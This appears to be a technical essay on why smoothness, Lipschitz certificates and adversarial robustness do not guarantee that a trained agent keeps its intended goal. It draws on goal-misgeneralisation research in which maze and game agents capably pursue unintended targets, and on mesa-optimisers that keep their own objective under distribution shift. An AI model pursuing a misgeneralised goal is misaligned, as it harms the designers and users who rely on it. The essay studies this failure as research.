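# Why input-space smoothness and norm-bounded adversarial robustness need not yield stable goals

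## The argument from smoothness to stable goals

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label, and a robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. Here, a network is smooth if a small change in the input can produce only a small change in the output. A norm measures the size of a change, for example as the straight-line distance between two inputs or the largest difference in any single number. Several methods make a network smoother. Lipschitz constraints cap the ratio of output change to input change. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights of each layer so that the layer cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed inputs to the training data so that the network learns to produce the correct outputs for them.

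AI safety researchers worry that a system may behave well throughout training and then, when its circumstances change, pursue something its designers never wanted. If small disturbances cannot change a network's outputs much, perhaps they cannot change its goals much either. That hope has a mathematical basis, but the argument has a gap, because a norm measures changes in numbers, and a change of circumstances often changes what the numbers mean.

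### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here that rule is a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more common. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward function as R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes a state, an action and the next state and returns a number.

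The reward function is no longer used once training ends. The agent's actions depend on its weights and observations, and the weights need not represent the reward they were trained on. We therefore need some care in saying what the trained agent's goal is, or whether it has one.

One approach defines a system's goal by its behaviour. The behavioural objective is the reward function that the system's behaviour appears to maximise across situations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, identify it with what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from the behaviour it would explain. This definition is broad, and as they point out, even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues use a stricter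 test. They attribute a goal to an agent only if its path through its environment is more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing some reward function than on the assumption that it is a mere "device" running a fixed rule. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also define goals by behaviour, and state that attributing a goal requires no inner representation of it and no "desire".

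The other approach is to look for a goal inside the network. A network might run its own search, generating possible plans and picking those that score well on some criterion it represents internally. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion its mesa-objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate the idea with PlaNet, an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of many candidate action sequences and another to rank them. In PlaNet, the ranking model is the natural place to look for a goal. They leave open how far networks without such built-in parts do something equivalent.

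Both notions matter most under distribution shift, when the cases a system meets in use come from a different distribution than its training cases. The observations may differ (new lighting, a new building), or the environment may respond differently to the same action. Either way, good scores in training are no longer reliable evidence that the system will perform well in use.

### Two readings of "stable goal"

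Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example that separates two things people might mean by a stable goal. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, and watching the agent there cannot reveal which goal it has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object.

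Suppose the system goes for the red object because it was pursuing red things all along. Then it shows goal constancy, meaning that it pursues the same thing in the new situation as in the old. But it lacks agreement with the intended goal, because what it pursues in the new situation is not what its designers want. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimisers in particular to show this unhelpful kind of constancy. A mesa-optimiser computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so a change in circumstances gives it no reason to depart from that objective, whatever its designers intended.

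Recent evidence suggests that trained agents keep something like a goal in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Twelve agents learned one target; the other 96 learned one target and then had a second stage of training with its own target. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, using 276 pairings that included colours and shapes absent from training, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They scored every object using part of an agent's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. These predictions identified the more popular object about 90% of the time, which is striking because training had not required a consistent ranking of objects.

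Brown and Young's agents kept their preferences for features of the first target through the second stage of training, even where the second target did not share those features. Part of what persisted was therefore a goal that the latest training no longer rewarded. The agents were trained in toy mazes, and the study examined training history rather than smoothness, but the result makes it hard to treat a goal's persistence as good in itself.

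### Why smoothness looks like a remedy

The case for smoothness starts from the discovery that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried, usually with changes too faint to see. On handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, whereas a network still got 51% right under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the images barely readable. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that is more than 99% confident that a picture shows a three-toed sloth. A change of at most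 0.0078 to each pixel makes it more than 99% confident that the picture shows a race car.

An agent's policy is also a neural network, so if a faint pattern can make a classifier label a sloth as a race car, a similar pattern might make an agent mistake a door for a wall or switch from one target to another. An agent that any flicker on its camera can redirect does not have a stable goal in any useful sense. Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed a way to make classifiers more robust. They suggested calculating the most that each layer can amplify a difference between inputs, multiplying these factors to get a bound for the whole network, and penalising large factors during training. Small enough factors rule out adversarial examples, though large ones do not prove that any exist.

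People who build controllers reason similarly. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) links a lower Lipschitz constant to smoother outputs and greater resistance to noise, but warns that using one constant for the whole input space can make the best policy unattainable. Outside robotics, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) lists AI safety protocols among the areas where Lipschitz guarantees may be useful.

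### The argument in four premises

Written out, the step from smooth networks to stable goals needs four premises:

1. Training can bound how much a system's outputs change per unit of change in its inputs.
2. The changes the system meets in deployment are small in that unit.
3. The goal the system acquired in training was the intended one.
4. Outputs that change little show an unchanged goal.

The conclusion is that the system goes on pursuing the intended goal in deployment.

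Suppose the bound is 2, so that outputs never move more than twice as far as inputs, and deployment shifts an observation by 0.01. The output then moves by at most 0.02. The bound and the small shift establish only this numerical limit. Concluding that the goal is stable requires assuming that steady outputs are a sign of a steady goal. Concluding that the stable goal is the *right* one also requires assuming that training instilled the right goal. Without the last assumption, the argument still supports goal constancy, but it does so equally for the agent that learned to chase red things.

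### The best case for it

Each premise has something going for it.

Sensitivity can be bounded, at least in small networks, and the bounds can improve adversarial robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on clean images, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the allowed adversarial changes grew larger.

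Much of what goes wrong in deployment comes from small changes to the input, such as noise, blur or poor light, and a defender of the argument can cite a theorem about small shifts. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) measures the shift between two distributions by how far one must move the examples of one to obtain the other. In one version of the result, a shift has size at most r if no example needs to move further than r. Suppose a model's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are, changes by no more than ε on average even under the worst change of size 2r to each training input. Then, with high probability, its expected loss on *any* distribution within r of the original exceeds its training loss by at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Intuitively, if every new case lies close to an old one,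 and the loss changes little around the old ones, it should not be much higher on the new ones. Consistent with this, adversarial training improved results in the paper's experiments on corrupted versions of two standard image collections and on shifted language data.

This result concerns prediction error, not goals, though a defender could fairly reply that an agent's lost reward is an error like any other. A more serious restriction, which Yi and colleagues state themselves, is that their bounds become uninformative when r is large. They give the move from photographs to cartoons as an example of a shift that is too large. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) argues more broadly that this way of measuring shift suits real settings poorly because real shifts are so diverse.

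A defender of the smoothness argument can use other methods to support the premise that training instilled the intended goal. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average reward with training to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Rare environments that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy have little effect on the average but can dominate the worst case. The paper proves that approximately optimising the average can leave an agent with the wrong goal, while approximately optimising the worst case cannot. In its grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods performed better, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. Combining such a method with a smoothness constraint would be more defensible than relying on smoothness alone.

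Finally, if "goal" means behavioural objective, outputs seem to determine goals almost by definition, because we infer that objective from behaviour. If the behaviour is the same, so is the objective, and it seems a small further inference that nearly the same behaviour means nearly the same objective.

The argument looks sound if an agent actually learned to reach doors and the only change is a grainier camera. A smoothness constraint is sensible in that case. The argument runs into problems when someone repaints the doors.

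### What is at stake

Inferring stable goals from smoothness is a mistake with practical consequences, because an agent can either lose its skill or keep it and pursue the wrong goal, and the second is usually much worse. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, a partner bot demonstrated the right order and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was useless but harmless. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and collected penalty after penalty, even though its observations included those penalties. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that random actions would usually have earned.

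Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence causes accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states. Ngo and colleagues add that ordinary improvements can make matters worse. If a planner like PlaNet has a biased ranking model, better predictions of what its actions will lead to will make it blunder less but reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

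Smoothness could have the same effect. A constraint that keeps sensor noise from disrupting an agent's pursuit of its goal does so whether the goal is right or wrong. If the goal is wrong, that noise may have been one of the things slowing the agent down.

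## What Lipschitz bounds, spectral normalisation and adversarial training guarantee

The first premise of the argument is that training can bound how far a network's outputs move per unit of change in its inputs. This premise has more mathematical support than the other three, and it largely holds. Engineers can build networks whose sensitivity they know in advance and use that knowledge to prove properties of individual decisions. However, the proofs cover smaller input changes than one might hope, and few useful ones exist yet for the kind of network behind today's language models.

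### The Lipschitz condition

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, which is the straight-line length (ℓ2) unless another is named. The smallest L for which the bound holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a function with one input and one output, this is the graph's steepest slope, so 3x has a constant of 3. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*).

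The Lipschitz condition covers every pair of inputs, including ones no camera would produce. This makes it a guarantee, but it also makes the exact constant NP-hard to compute, even for ordinary networks. An exact method that stays fast as networks grow is therefore unlikely to exist.

An upper bound is much easier, because a network is a chain of layers. Suppose a layer g has a constant of 2 and the next layer, h, has a constant of 3. Two inputs that start 0.1 apart are at most 0.2 apart after g and at most 0.6 apart after h. In general,

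‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(h) · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(h) · Lip(g) · ‖x − x′‖,

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. Repeating the step for each further layer shows that the constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Adding b does not change the distance between two inputs because it shifts both equally. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some others have smaller constants, including the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, correcting an earlier figure of 1.

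The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, or spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. A three-layer ReLU network whose matrices have spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 3 therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which gives the matrix a norm of 1. Vectors in the direction that the matrix used to stretch most now keep their length, and no vector gets longer. In the three-layer example, this lowers the bound for the network from 9 to 1.

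The work lies in finding the largest singular value, since a full decomposition of every matrix after every training step would be slow. The usual shortcut is power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of the largest singular value.
3. Multiply Wv by the transpose of W (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped) and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
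4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the estimate settles.

Each round enlarges the part of v along the most-stretched direction more than the rest, so v gradually turns towards that direction. If a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and v starts halfway between the two axes, the first three estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. The true value is 3.

These estimates approach the true value from below. Someone who stopped after the first round would divide by 2.24 and believe the layer's norm was 1, when it was really 1.34. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that any guarantee computed from such an underestimate is too generous, and they recommend methods that approach from above. They also describe a check by Tobler, Syeda and Murray of the program that issues guarantees for one well-known type of Lipschitz network. The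 underlying theorem was sound, but the program did not meet its assumptions. In one demonstration, the program declared 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits safe from changes up to length 1.58, while attacks found successful changes within that length for an even larger share.

A low Lipschitz constant also doesn't make a network robust by itself. Dividing the output scores of a finished network by 9 lowers its bound from 9 to 1, but its decisions are exactly as fragile as before because the gaps between its scores shrink by the same factor. The constraint has to act during training, so that the network learns to keep its scores well apart without amplifying differences between inputs. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) reports that normalising the layers only at the end works poorly because it compresses the range of the outputs.

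### From a bound to a certificate

For a classifier, we want to know how far an input can move before the predicted label changes. Let F be the function that maps an input x to a list of label scores, and suppose its Lipschitz constant is at most L. Let y be the label with the top score at x, and let j be any other label. The prediction stays y as long as F_y − F_j stays positive for every j.

Suppose a disturbance δ changes the input. The list of scores then moves by some vector Δ, whose length is at most L · ‖δ‖. The gap shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount. If each moves by t, the gap closes by 2t, while Δ has a length of √(t² + t²) = √2 · t. The gap can therefore close by at most √2 times the length of Δ, which is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. No disturbance shorter than

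(top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

can change the decision. This number is the certificate. If the top two scores are 3.1 and 1.7 and L is 1, the certificate is 1.4 / √2, or about 0.99. If the only known bound is 9, the same scores certify a radius of just 0.11. For ℓ∞, the norm that records the largest change in any one number, a factor of 2 replaces √2.

Computing the certificate requires L and the scores from one run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on the same picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Designers train such networks with a loss function that penalises any gap too small for the radius they want.

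The same formula works for an agent that scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. It guarantees that small disturbances will not change the chosen action.

Brau and colleagues state that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier is wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for every picture within the certified distance. Certifying correctness would require access to the right answer at the moment of use, and they write that no current approach comes close to this. For the maze agent that learned to chase red things, a large certified radius proves that noise within that radius will not divert it from the red object.

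Researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test cases in which the classifier is right and its certificate reaches a stated radius ε. The radius is proved mathematically, but correctness is judged against labels that people gave the test cases, and accuracy on those cases carries over to new ones only to the extent that they resemble the test set.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

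Adversarial training tries to make a network robust without bounding its constant. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the disturbance that raises the network's loss the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A low training loss would prove robustness on the training examples if the search always found the worst disturbance, but in practice it finds a bad one that may not be the worst. Suppose the search finds a disturbance that raises the loss on a picture to 0.4, when another of the same size would have raised it to 2.5. Training then adjusts the weights against the first disturbance, and an attacker with a better search can still find the second.

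Adversarial training therefore comes with no certificate. Researchers can only attack the finished network and count how often they fail, and stronger attacks have repeatedly brought such counts down for defences without guarantees. The counts can still be impressive. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the best adversarially trained network that Brau and colleagues report withstood known attacks with 74% accuracy, after training on 300 million generated images. (Whether such training also makes a network rely on better features is a separate question.)

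Randomised smoothing takes an existing classifier and wraps it in a vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of the input barely changes the overall mix of noisy copies, so it barely changes the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading labels win shares p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

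(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is about 0.64. If the vote is 99% to 1%, it rises to about 1.16.

Randomised smoothing gives a Lipschitz guarantee in another form. After the Φ⁻¹ conversion, each label's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the underlying classifier. Smoothing can therefore certify a vote over a network whose own Lipschitz constant is unknown. But the certificate covers the vote, not a single run of the network, and it holds only with high probability because p_A and p_B are estimated from a sample. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and the number of runs needed at thousands to tens of thousands per image. It describes even that error rate as too high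 where security is critical.

| Method | What it establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | No change below the certificate alters the decision | Lower accuracy on clean inputs |
| Adversarial training | The attacks tried so far mostly fail | Expensive training, and no proof |
| Randomised smoothing | With high probability, no change below the radius alters the vote | Thousands of runs per decision |

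Spectral normalisation is one way to build the Lipschitz-bounded network in the top row. Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

### How large the certified radii are

Hu and colleagues have scaled Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers the furthest, to two billion parameters. Their network, LipNeXt, uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve a vector's length and have singular values that all equal 1. Spectral normalisation, by contrast, divides all of a matrix's singular values by the same number, so directions that were already weak become weaker. An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so the researchers use an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal and corrects accumulated rounding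 errors once per pass through the data.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, classified 57.0% of test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at that radius. A separate model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier Lipschitz network at that radius. Results were much better on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where a 512-million-parameter version trained with extra generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

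A radius of 1 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, a change of length 1 moves each by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The change that made a classifier mistake a sloth for a race car moved each pixel by at most 0.0078. In an image of this size, such a change could have a length of about 3, well outside the radius that the best model certifies for 22% of its test images.

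Still, these proofs cover every disturbance within the radius, and bigger models have kept improving them. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the network became four times wider. I therefore expect certified radii to keep growing. The more lasting limit for the argument about goals is that the proofs concern only the length of a disturbance.

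### Why standard self-attention has no global constant

LipNeXt does not use self-attention, the central component of the transformers on which large language models are based. A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, apart from multiplication by some fixed matrices. The weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the input helps determine the factors that multiply it. Self-attention therefore can't be treated simply as a layer with a fixed maximum stretch.

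Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Their proof uses a token whose value is zero. All its dot products are zero, so every token gets equal weight and the output is the plain average. If this token changes slightly and the other tokens are far apart, its dot products with them change a great deal, and the weights shift sharply towards some tokens and away from others.

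Suppose each token is a single number, the tokens are 0, s and −s, and the learned matrices are set to 1. As the first token moves away from zero, its output initially changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no single Lipschitz constant L bounds the rate for every s.

Normalisation layers in real transformers keep the vectors entering self-attention within a fixed range, and within such a range self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that this constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. They also measured the local sensitivity of self-attention in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on real text, and found growth closer to the fourth root of n. At that rate, a text 100 times as long would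 make self-attention about 3 times as sensitive, compared with 10 times under the √n bound. Inputs they constructed to be difficult did reach the √n rate, so measurements on ordinary text understate what an adversary could do.

These results cover only self-attention. The standard normalisation layer can also amplify changes without limit as the numbers within a token become nearly equal, so several groups have redesigned the components. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance between tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant if two of the learned matrices are the same. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer whose output has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to one designated input, the query, when the surrounding context is fixed. The constant with respect to the context is also finite, but not necessarily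 1.

### The price of a bounded transformer

Besides the small image classifiers described earlier, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound. They rescaled the dot products in self-attention, removed the normalisation layers and capped the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. They also replaced the usual shortcut around each block, which adds the block's input to its output, with a weighted average of the two, since adding can double the difference between two inputs even when the block does not increase it.

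With the caps set to 1, a transformer with 145 million parameters had a Lipschitz bound of 10. It predicted the next token of web text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to raise the caps to 16 and train on four times as much text. The bound then rose to 10^264. (They measure changes by the largest average size of any one token's vector, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ℓ2 constants above.)

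A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is valid but useless for certification, because dividing any gap between a real model's scores by it gives a radius far below the computer's rounding error. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers, the older design that processes a picture in small overlapping patches.

### A loose bound is not a measurement

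The figure of 10^264 is an upper limit on how much the matched transformer can magnify a small change. It combines the worst case of every layer, so the network would reach it only if one disturbance hit the worst case of each layer in turn.

The product of the layers' norms usually overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant, because different layers stretch inputs most in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With dozens of layers, such overestimates multiply. Activation functions make the bound looser still. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound doesn't use the particular shape of ReLU, since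 it would hold for any activation function with a constant of 1.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) measured how large the slack can be by comparing the product bound with a lower bound, the greatest sensitivity found at actual data points. For a small network with two-dimensional inputs, the product bound was 389 and the lower bound 136. Checking a million points across the whole input range raised the lower bound only to 144. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. For ResNet18, a smaller related network, a search for more sensitive inputs by blending the images to which it was most sensitive raised the measured sensitivities by less than a factor of two.

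On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the matched transformer also operated far from the worst case that its bound allows. Its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline.

Low measured sensitivity is encouraging, but it cannot replace a certificate, because random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples and a search over data points and their blends could miss them too. For a transformer like this one, the evidence is consistent with a network that is fairly smooth almost everywhere, but nobody can currently prove a useful bound for it directly. Randomised smoothing could still certify a vote over many noisy runs, though this takes more computation and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

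## Small changes in numbers and small changes in meaning

The argument's second premise is that the changes a system encounters in deployment are small in the bound's norm. But the size of a change in a norm is a poor guide to what it means for the task, because a small change can reverse what an agent ought to do and a large one can make no difference.

The designer chooses the norm. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, and note that someone has to decide what "small" means before proving anything. The usual choices are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A worked example shows how each measures two ordinary changes to a picture.

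### A moved coin and a brighter room

Suppose an agent plays a simple video game and sees each frame as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so a frame contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The designers want the agent to collect a coin, which takes up 5 by 5 pixels of the frame.

Now move the coin to another part of the frame. The 25 pixels that showed the coin now show background, and 25 background pixels now show the coin. With three values per pixel, 150 numbers change. If each changes by 0.5, the ℓ2 distance between the two frames is

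√(150 × 0.5²) = √37.5 ≈ 6.1.

Next, put the coin back and brighten the whole frame by adding 0.1 to every value. All 12,288 numbers change, and the distance is

√(12,288 × 0.1²) = √122.88 ≈ 11.1.

By this measure, the brighter frame is nearly twice as far from the original as the frame with the moved coin. But the agent should act the same in the brighter frame as in the original, and take a new route when the coin has moved. The ℓ2 distance also doesn't depend on how far the coin moves once its old and new positions no longer overlap, so moves of 5 and 50 pixels both give a distance of 6.1.

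The ℓ∞ norm reverses the ranking, giving 0.5 for the coin and 0.1 for the brightening. This order seems to fit the meaning of the changes better, but only because the coin contrasts strongly with its background. If the coin differed from its background by 0.03 instead of 0.5, the brightening would be the larger change in both norms.

| Change to the frame | Numbers that change | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
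| Coin moves elsewhere | 150 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Coin moves by one pixel | 30 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Faint coin moves elsewhere | 150 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 12,288 | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| Every value rises by 0.01 | 12,288 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

Researchers mostly work with radii far smaller than the first of these changes. Hu and colleagues say the widely used ℓ2 radius is 36/255 (about 0.14) for Lipschitz networks and 1 for randomised smoothing. In ℓ∞, the standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (about 0.03). Work on game-playing agents uses smaller radii. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues trained agents that still earned high rewards on unfamiliar ProcGen levels under attacks of 5/255. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) uses 1/255 for Atari games.

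Moving the coin changes the input by about 6 times the larger ℓ2 radius and 16 times the largest ℓ∞ radius. Brightening the room changes it by about 11 and 3 times those radii, respectively. The comparison is rough because the ℓ2 radii come from work on photographs. A certificate of the usual size therefore covers neither change. The network may still cope with the brighter room, since a certificate is only a lower limit on what a network tolerates.

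Moving the faint coin, by contrast, changes the frame by no more than 1 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. If an agent has an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 for a frame with the faint coin on the left, it provably takes the same action when the coin is on the right. If the correct action depends on the coin's position, the certificate guarantees that the agent gets at least one of the two frames wrong.

A designer could completely remove a uniform brightening by subtracting the frame's average value from every pixel before passing the frame to the network. A shadow across half the room, or a new colour of wallpaper, would need its own correction, and the designer would have to know about the change beforehand.

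### Averages over many situations

A defender of smoothness can give up on covering every single frame and bound the average instead. The tool for this is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Match every training frame with a deployment frame, and take the average distance between matched frames. The Wasserstein distance W is that average for the cheapest possible matching:

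W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all ways of matching x from P with x′ from Q, of the average of ‖x − x′‖.

P is the distribution of training frames, and Q is the distribution of deployment frames. Yi and colleagues used distances of the same family in their theorem on small shifts.

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality describes W in a second way. Take any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and compare its average under P with its average under Q. The largest gap that any such function can show is exactly W, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) sets out. For a function f with a Lipschitz constant of L, it follows that

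| average of f under Q − average of f under P | ≤ L · W(P, Q).

We can check this inequality by pairing the frames so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is W. Within each pair, f differs by at most L times the distance between the two frames, so on average it differs by at most L · W. Researchers still use this bound. For example, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses it to limit how much a model's expected loss can change between its training data and the data it is later used on.

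The duality bound applies more widely than a certificate because it allows a few large changes. If the coin has moved in 1 frame out of 100 and the other 99 are unchanged, W is at most 0.061. The average output of a function with L = 1 then changes by at most 0.061, even though no certificate of the usual size covers the frames where the coin has moved.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses a similar idea to guarantee accuracy. The classifier adds random noise to its input, as in randomised smoothing. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, and a function ψ limits how quickly that overlap shrinks as the inputs move apart. If the new distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the old one, average accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε). The experiments include colour shifts, and the accuracy estimates usually hold with a probability of 99.9%. A defender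 can therefore hope for a guarantee over a whole distribution when the lighting changes.

The coin example supports the argument less well. Suppose the coin is in one place in every training frame and in another place in every deployment frame. If we match each frame with its own altered version, the distance between them is 6.1 per pair. No other matching gives a smaller average distance, because the average frame has also moved by 6.1, and matched frames cannot on average be closer together than the two average frames are. So W is 6.1, and with L = 1, the bound allows the average output to move by as much as 6.1.

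If the output is a score between 0 and 1, its average can't change by more than 1 anyway. A score that averages 1 in training and 0 in deployment easily satisfies the bound, so the bound rules out nothing. This is still true if the coin is scattered over the rest of the frame, because the 75 values at its old position still change by 0.5 in every frame, which keeps W at 4.3 or more.

A Lipschitz constant small enough to make the bound informative would also leave the agent little ability to react to the coin. The bound doesn't rule anything out until L falls below about 0.16, and it keeps the average score within 0.1 of its old value only once L falls to about 0.016. Because the constant applies to every input, no score in a network with L = 0.016 can change by more than 0.1 when the coin moves, even in frames where the agent should turn around.

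### Ignoring a change that matters

Researchers call this opposite failure excessive invariance, in which the network keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier that gives every input the same label. No disturbance can change its decision, but it is useless. The paper also compares two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One adds a nearly invisible disturbance with an ℓ2 length of 24.3. The other replaces the ball with a strawberry, a change with a length of 23.2. A classifier that labels the original correctly and ignores every disturbance of length up to 24.3 must also label the strawberry a tennis ball.

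A year later, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) generalized the argument. An input's true label is the one people would give it, and ε* is the length of the shortest change to the input that changes that label. A distance fits the task if inputs with the same true label always lie closer together than inputs with different ones. If the distance doesn't fit, some inputs can be changed by more than ε* and keep their true label. A network that is robust only up to ε* may still give a wrong answer after such a change, but making it robust beyond ε* means that it gives its old answer to an input whose true label has changed.

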